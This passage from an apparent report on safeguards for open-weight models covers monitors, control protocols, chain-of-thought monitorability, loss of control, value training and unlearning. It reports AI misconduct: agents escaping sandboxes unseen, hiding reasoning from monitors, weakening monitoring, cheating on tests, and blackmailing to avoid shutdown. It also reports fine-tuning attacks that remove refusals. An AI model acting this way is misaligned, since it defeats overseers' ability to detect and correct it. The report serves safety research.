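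A downloaded guard model is still weaker than the same filter run by a provider. An attacker can download it too and practise against it in private, whereas every attempt on a hosted filter passes through the provider's computers, and the provider may respond by fixing the filter or banning the account. The hospital also sees only its own traffic, so if someone tries the same trick at ten hospitals, each may take it for an isolated case unless they share reports.

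Probes suit a hospital with limited computing power, since running the model already produces the internal states that probes read. But developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model. A hospital that fine-tunes its copy would probably have to do the same, and it may lack the staff. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that organisations without enough AI experts can develop blind spots and become overconfident. One participant asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment cut off from outside networks, but Rao and colleagues report no answer.

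A provider can help the operator by publishing a guard model with the weights, along with the thresholds it used, the false alarms it measured and a way to report what the filter misses. The hospital then has to test the filter on its own requests, because a threshold that works for general chat may block a large share of its legitimate questions about poisons and infections.

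## Monitoring what the model itself does

Filters and account checks guard against people who misuse a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long, multi-step tasks. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test it was taking. Two kinds of safeguard address this danger. A run-time monitor checks what an agent does while it works, and a control protocol limits what the agent may do unchecked.

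### How monitors and control protocols work

The simplest monitors read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. Others read its chain of thought, the written reasoning many models use to work through a problem before they act. A monitor can also use probes on the model's internal states, as misuse filters do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews the actions and reasoning of another. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

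Written reasoning can give an earlier warning than actions. If an agent writes that it will look for the test answers on somebody else's server, a monitor can halt it before it tries. A monitor that reads only actions sees a series of commands, each of which may look routine. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in monitoring reasoning, but warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it ineffective. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for the method to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may fail to do if it is too weak or colludes with the model.

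Large developers combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Probes run first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

A control protocol is designed for a model that may be trying to do harm and to hide it, so its rules cannot depend on the model's cooperation. A typical protocol gives the agent only the permissions its task requires. A second model scores how suspicious each action is, and the most suspicious actions wait for a person's approval. The second model is often older and weaker, because two copies of the same model might collude. To test the protocol, a team has the agent attack and measures how often it succeeds.

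Such a protocol is only as good as the model doing the checking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its priorities ways to verify that supervising models are trustworthy. It also suggests using non-agentic AI systems to supervise agents.

### Who can run them offline

A test of this strategy should check whether somebody would notice an agent starting to do serious damage and stop it in time. The strategy is operator-dependent, like the hospital's monitor in the earlier example, so an honest operator can apply it but an attacker will not. An operator who downloads only the weights has no monitor until they install one. A careless fine-tuner can keep the monitor running but should test it again, since retraining may change how the model writes its reasoning.

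The UK AI Security Institute has shown that an organisation can do this work for models it did not build. In August 2026 it reported that agents it had given internet access for a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. These measures all apply to the agent's surroundings, so an operator could also use them with a downloaded model.

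An honest offline operator can also see more than a customer of a hosted model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of a model's reasoning providers show their customers. OpenAI provides summaries and withholds the original text. Anthropic can show the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models leave the reasoning out by default. A hospital that runs downloaded weights can read all the reasoning the model writes and train probes on its internal states, while with a hosted model it would have to trust the provider to do this.

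### What is lost without the provider

A provider can use its licence to require operators to monitor their copies, but it cannot make them do so or see who complies. Tse and colleagues also note that use restrictions are not reliably carried over when people modify a model and upload it again. A government could require hospitals to monitor their agents, but it would struggle to find copies on private machines.

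Small operators may also lack the staff for monitoring. According to Mills, a researcher concluded from the Hugging Face incident that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Even with that help, somebody has to deal with the alarms. Suppose a hospital's agents take 200,000 actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, those 200 false alarms would take about 33 hours of work every day. A higher alarm threshold would reduce the work, but the monitor would miss more incidents.

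Rare failures are harder to learn from when each operator sees only its own. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a provider whose agents handle ten million tasks a day would see it about a hundred times daily and could soon find the pattern. A hospital with 2,000 tasks a month would have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing it at least once in a year. Shared reports would help only if operators recognised the incidents.

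Finally, nobody can halt every copy of a model once its weights are published. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. A company that has published a model's weights can do this only to the copies on its own servers.

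### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring is also getting weaker for reasons unrelated to who runs the model. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could erode, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, the institute's researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that much of this erosion was under way. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

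One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports these figures. Both times are estimates, but the difference is large. A monitor can learn less from a model's written reasoning when the model can work out more without writing.

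Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult for them. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so its result does not show how often models do it unprompted.

In a third experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, from a developer the institute did not name, did so in 32%.

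The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Models also detect that they are being observed. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

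*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text written by other models.

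Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. As recently as March 2026, the company had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Models' difficulty controlling their reasoning helps monitoring, but that advantage now looks temporary.

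All these causes take effect before release, so a downloaded copy is as hard to monitor as a hosted copy of the same model. The models named in the institute's tests are hosted. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind hosted ones, so offline operators may face the same difficulty within about a year. An operator who fine-tunes a model on another model's answers might make it harder to monitor. Offline operators can keep using an older model whose reasoning they can still follow, since nobody can retire it, but they give up some capability.

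The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. For example, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their written reasoning in those cases was transparent. But a safety plan should rely less on reading reasoning and more on restricting permissions, because an agent without access to patient records cannot leak them, however little of its reasoning it writes down.

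### Does open release make loss of control worse?

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out because they lacked evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

The known incidents give them some support. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* indicates that the incidents involved the companies' own internal models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent them. The most capable models, which would be hardest to contain, also tend to stay with their developers. The Singapore Consensus similarly discusses open weights mainly as a misuse problem, and loss of control mainly as a problem of advanced AI development.

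People find incidents where they look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have logs and staff to investigate incidents, while somebody running an agent on a rented server may have neither. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what models can do. Official warning systems are affected too. The lowest of five warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies when nobody has observed any sign of trouble, so it would also apply if nobody were monitoring.

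Experiments also suggest that an agent's surroundings matter a great deal. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models in ten kinds of ordinary work, putting them under strong pressure to reach a goal, weakening their constraints and leaving an unsafe action open. Under these conditions, the rate of loss of control ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another. The violations disappeared when the constraints were restored. Neither the pressure nor the ability to do something unsafe caused them on its own.

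The experiment did not compare hosted with offline use, but it suggests what could happen if offline operators configure their agents carelessly, because no provider can restore the constraints. Casper and colleagues also point out that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom could modify a copy to introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger.

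Parts of Tse and colleagues' own framework support this point. They warn that a flaw in one base model, such as the ability to game monitoring, can spread to many applications. They also adopt the older framework's red lines, including those for loss of control, but give developers little guidance on how open release might bring a model closer to crossing them.

Offline copies of a model could do more damage than hosted ones even if both misbehaved equally often, because open release affects how soon somebody notices the misbehavior and whether anyone can stop the other copies. Tse and colleagues are right that nobody has shown open release to make models misbehave more often, but that is a poor reason to leave the risk out.

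Comparing models would supply some of the missing evidence. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares 13 models, both open and proprietary. Most detect monitoring, and they differ mainly in whether they act against it. Tests like these could show whether open models, or popular modified versions of them, are more likely to misbehave, but they cannot measure how well operators monitor their copies.

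For that, researchers would need to follow the same model in hosted and offline use, with equally thorough logs and similar tasks. They could count incidents per million tasks and measure how long each took to stop. Operators who volunteer are probably more careful than most, so a separate survey would need to measure how many operators run a monitor or restrict their agents' permissions. Similar incident rates and stopping times, together with widespread monitoring, would support Tse and colleagues. If offline incidents lasted much longer, or most operators ran no monitor, loss of control would belong in their framework even if the models behaved no worse.

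## Refusal training and training for good values

Filters and monitors work only while somebody runs them. A provider can also train a model to behave well before release, and the effects of that training are in the weights, so they go wherever the weights go. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so it guards mainly against malicious users. Value training aims at good conduct in general, including in situations nobody foresaw, so it also guards against a model that causes harm without being asked to. "Values" here means steady tendencies in what a model does.

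### How refusal training works

Safety data can be a small share of fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed a public fine-tuning recipe. They first trained their models on over two million example conversations, of which more than 100,000 concerned safety. They then used more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which about 26,000 concerned safety.

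They learned from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method. Suppose the better answer is a refusal, r, and the worse one is a harmful answer, h. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(h)/p₀(h))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ the probability it gave before this training, β a constant, and σ the same function as in the formula for a probe. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for losing the knowledge that h contains, so the training can succeed while the knowledge stays where it was.

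*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the effect of refusal training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer and in a small share of the model's weights. Each token depends partly on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal, and training can produce refusals mostly by changing the opening. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

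### How value training works

No developer can write an example for every situation a model will meet. In one widely used test, for example, a model working as an agent reads a company's email and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of tool use.

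Alignment pretraining is meant to close such gaps early. A model's training data includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves that way. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, they added artificial documents describing AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training data.

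The models then answered 4,174 questions, each a choice between a good and a bad course of action. The added documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from a textbook. The textbook column below therefore better shows whether the lesson carried over to new situations.

| Material about AI in the training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
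|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first model was close to choosing at random, which would give 50%, but the drop to 6% on the textbook questions is still large. Adding the documents lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a provider could apply the method to a model it has already built. But choosing an option in a written question is very different from acting well as an agent, and these models were too small to work as agents.

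Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program published in May 2026, adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. In the added stage, the model trains on artificial memos, reports and blog posts that discuss the spec and explain the reasons for it. It is then fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour.

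The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a small experiment that shows the effect. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical cheese preferences. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and it went on to favour pro-American policy positions. The other had first been trained on documents that attributed them to affordability, and it went on to favour accessible products in art and fashion.

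The main experiment used scenarios like the blackmail test. The rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its rules before answering, the rates were 14% and 48%, respectively. Specs that gave reasons also worked better than bare lists of rules, which models tended to reinterpret to justify doing harm.

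Kutasov and colleagues found much the same with Claude. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in scenarios very like the test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas worked at least as well with far less data, even though those conversations looked nothing like the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's name for its spec) and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

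Value training can also use reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When they used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including one that measures cheating on impossible coding tasks.

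### The ordinary user, and what CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Both kinds of training still work when someone downloads a model and runs it without modifying it. The provider doesn't have to watch the model in use, and the operator doesn't have to install anything. How much protection the user gets depends on how good the training was.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured refusals in an open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filters, as a self-hosting operator might, so the refusals it saw came from the model's training.

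In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. If a model refuses based on how a request is worded, a criminal can get help by wording it as a professional would. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on, so better refusal training may explain only part of that difference.

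Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and Anthropic had found the same effect with the disguises that fool its filters. The model resisted hijacking well, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. No publicly known attack in CAISI's test succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model did eventually succeed, after more attempts than it needed against other open-weight models but fewer than against closed American ones. An honest operator benefits from this resistance without doing anything.

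All these tests measure resistance to people who can only send the model text. Someone who hosts the model can also alter it, and CAISI states that doing so can circumvent the safeguards on open weights, however well they resist prompts. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it calls its findings a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A planner can use the findings to judge what patients could get out of a hospital's GLM-5.2 chatbot, but not what the hospital's engineers could.

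Resistance to jailbreak prompts also weakens over time once a model has been downloaded. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 for every user at once, but Z.ai cannot update the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded. A prompt that defeats the model's refusals will therefore keep working on each copy unless its operator installs a corrected version or adds a filter.

If a model's weights are fixed, the list of known prompts that get past its refusals can only grow, so a refusal rate measured at release is likely to overstate how often the model will refuse a year later. These prompts matter most for people who lack the skill to retrain a model, since copying a published prompt takes no skill.

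### The careless fine-tuner

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) recounts that this happened with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. A firm that trains a model on its own customer service records could make the model refuse less, and would notice only if it tested for that.

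The problem remains open, and two papers from September and October 2026, *When Safety Routing Breaks* and *Safety Offset Learning*, study it. *Safety Offset Learning* cites work showing that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones do more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three models that take speech as input on harmless recordings chosen for this resemblance, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose from below 10% to as much as 87%. Because the recordings were picked for their effect, 87% is closer to a worst case than to what an average fine-tuner should expect.

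Values can erode in the same way. Seawell and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on documents about compassion for animals, and fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. The model's score on a test of compassion fell from 60% to 36% after the helpfulness examples. After the coding examples it was 65%, a change small enough to be chance. Helpfulness data may do more harm because they overlap more with what the earlier training taught. But when they used reinforcement learning instead, the score fell with both kinds of data. The English version of the test has only 30 questions, and animal compassion may be an unusually fragile value, since users seldom ask for it.

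A few bad examples in an otherwise harmless dataset can do even more damage. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

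The altered model could still describe the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. An operator therefore has to check a fine-tuned model's values by testing how it acts when following them means giving something up, not by asking about them.

Training a model on bad data about one subject can also make it behave badly on others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on subtly dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, giving extreme answers on unrelated subjects, and the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI had no consistent advantage. A clinic could accidentally cause this by training a model on records full of bad advice.

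### The determined attacker

An attacker who holds the weights can remove refusals with little effort. In the 2023 research, as few as ten specially designed examples were enough. Casper and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so even training designed to resist fine-tuning can only make this harder for the first attacker, who can then share the altered model.

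Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured how much training for good values adds to refusal training. They used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained some copies further on a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and being honest. Then they rewarded all the copies for answering harmful requests written in one style.

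Before the attack, gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After only 60 steps of training, it gave them to 82%. The rate for the copies with value training was 60% at that point, but by 120 steps the rates were roughly equal. The models lost little of their general ability.

Rewarding the copies for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change but still left them at 65%. A real attacker would have no reason to include such rewards. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards didn't help much either.

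The copies with value training had retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning contained an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The figure for the original model was 34%. An honest operator who is retraining a model could watch for such arguments as a warning that it is learning to break its rules, but the attacker can ignore them.

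### Do values last longer than refusals?

Much seems to depend on whether the later training conflicts with the values. Tice and colleagues gave their models the refusal and helpfulness training described above. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. They then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code, and the rates hardly changed.

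Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that the gains from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But this was a mild test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training on mathematics, coding and related questions. None of this training worked against good behaviour. The documents still made some difference on the original multiple-choice questions. In realistic chats, however, the model did about as well as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and on agent tasks neither clearly differed from a model trained on no such documents.

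OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model. Its experiment left out safety training, which might have reinforced the documents' effect. Its documents only described fictional scenarios, while those of Kutasov and colleagues also explained a particular constitution and the reasons behind it. The two results are therefore compatible, but they make it risky to assume that one developer's success will carry over to another's model.

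The later training method also matters. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 under ordinary fine-tuning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the most profitable option.

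When training directly rewards bad behaviour, good values last little longer than refusals in the rewarded behaviour, but they may better protect the model's other behaviour. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks, those with value training still learned to cheat at coding, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated writing tasks. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often, while the rate of lying barely rose in the models with value training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model and a comparison model to give unsafe medical answers, and theirs lost less of its good behaviour, though they have yet to isolate the cause.

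As a side effect of value training, models on one set of coding tasks tended to cheat where it was harder to spot, so monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats. An operator who relies on both value training and a monitor should test them together.

The fairest comparison would train one copy of a base model only to refuse and another only on values, then give both the same further training. None of these studies did this. Khursheed and colleagues added values to a model that already refused, and this delayed the attack about as long even when they left the rule against harm out of the constitution. Extra training of some other kind might have slowed the attack just as well.

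Li's team had not tested Model Spec Midtraining against reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues tested a related method that borrows from it, but only on one model of modest size, which they changed only through small additions to its weights. Value training is worth having for a hospital that wants a reliable agent, provided the hospital tests the agent's behaviour again after any fine-tuning. A provider that publishes weights cannot count on value training to stop an attacker.

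## Unlearning and training that resists modification

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can still reach it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after the model has acquired it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard, whether refusal or unlearning, working after later changes to the weights.

### How unlearning works

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A team assembles a forget set, which holds the material to remove, such as technical papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set, which holds material the model should still handle well. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

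loss = F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. F, the forget term, falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. R, the retain term, is the model's error on the retain set, and the constant λ sets how much that error counts. If λ is too small, the model loses general ability along with the dangerous material. If it is too large, the model forgets little.

Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the forget set, but that error can rise without limit and make training unstable. Negative preference optimisation adapts DPO, the method behind much refusal training, and treats the forget set as examples of worse answers. RMU pushes the model's internal states on dangerous text towards random noise.

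Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, and random guessing scores 25%. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut Llama 3 8B's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on other subjects fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%.

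### Hidden or removed

A low score on an unlearning test can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it no longer uses it when asked in the usual way. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that rephrasing the questions, or adding a few worked examples before them, could raise accuracy on these tests more than tenfold.

How quickly a model relearns is better evidence. A model never trained on a subject has to learn every fact from new data, whereas one whose knowledge is only suppressed needs just a small correction. The best baseline is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained one. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more, so some of the knowledge must have survived.

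Training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most such tests. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, instead fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. They then tested the models on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group, and the models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the new training data did not contain them, the answers must still have been in the weights.

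Unlearning is easy to reverse partly because it changes so little. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, it mostly alters the few directions in which the model's internal states vary most, and relearning reverses those changes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds that negative preference optimisation leaves the weights at a point where even a small shift undoes the forgetting. It also reports that researchers brought an unlearned model's biology score back to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, by intervening on its internal states without changing any weights.

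Newer methods slow relearning without preventing it. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods but fell short of a model retrained without the data. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that leaked almost nothing in a test on TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors, but it too became less effective after the model trained on the removed facts for a single pass. TOFU may also be an easy test, because models learn its facts in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warn that results on such facts may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining, where a model would pick up most of its knowledge of dangerous biology.

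Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless text about a related topic, and sometimes an unrelated one, restored unlearned content. Doshi and Stickland used unrelated data to restore almost all of the performance a model had before unlearning. A hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own records could therefore bring back unwanted knowledge, and its ordinary tests would not show this.

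The unlearned model may also be less useful to the hospital. The survey describes a side effect in which words from the forget set spoil the model's answers when they appear in harmless questions. A question about treating an infection could easily contain such a word.

### Training against a simulated attacker

If relearning is the weakness, a provider can rehearse it. Tamirisa and colleagues do this with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start from a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning, and then search for weights that minimise

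λ₁ · E[T(a(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the weights that the provider will publish.
- a is a simulated attack, drawn at random from a set of fine-tuning attacks, and a(θ) is the weights after that attack.
- T measures the harm that remains in the attacked model. For weapons knowledge, it is the model's confidence when it predicts dangerous text, so T is lowest when the model has no idea which token comes next.
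- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- R is the retain term. It adds the model's error on harmless text to a penalty for letting its internal states on that text drift from where they started.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

In unlearning, the forget term applies to the model as it stands. Here the corresponding term applies to the model after somebody has attacked it. One round of training goes like this:

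1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.
2. Give the attacked copy some dangerous text, and calculate which changes to its weights would make its predictions less confident.
3. Do the same with other simulated attacks and average the changes.
4. Calculate which changes to the original weights would keep the model good at harmless text.
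5. Apply both sets of changes to the original weights, discard the copies and start again.

TAR's fifth step relies on the assumption that the first set of changes, which suits the attacked copy, also suits the original. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each change through all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far more computation.

The choice of T matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier method, which aimed to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going. When they minimised confidence instead, they eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

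They trained for 750 rounds and then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B and includes LLMU as a second unlearning method.

| Safeguard | Biology score before attack | Average biology score after attacks | Score on other subjects before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
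| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept the biology score near chance but lowered scores on other subjects by almost 13 points. It was less effective for refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### What outside testers found

Tamirisa and colleagues first reported that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but they lowered this to hundreds in a later version of their paper. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the same code and settings but shuffling the training data. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt with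 each attack raised it above 60%. An attacker can keep the best of five attempts, so the best result matters more than the average.

RepNoise, another defence, failed in the same way. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In some of the reruns, the protected model ended up about as harmful as a model with no defence.

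Qi and colleagues also found that TAR damaged the model more than the original tests had shown. The protected model's score on school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Training it on the retain set, the material it was supposed to keep, largely restored its score on the dangerous biology questions as well.

Casper and colleagues see a wider pattern in which developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testing puts the state of the art at several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. Qi and colleagues' attacks used 32 or 64 examples per step, so 500 such steps would cover 16,000 to 32,000 examples. The reruns are stronger evidence because they compare like with like.

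In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to make such comparisons routine. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a careless operator might; six use harmful data; and one alters the model's internal states. For each model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Another program rated answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1.

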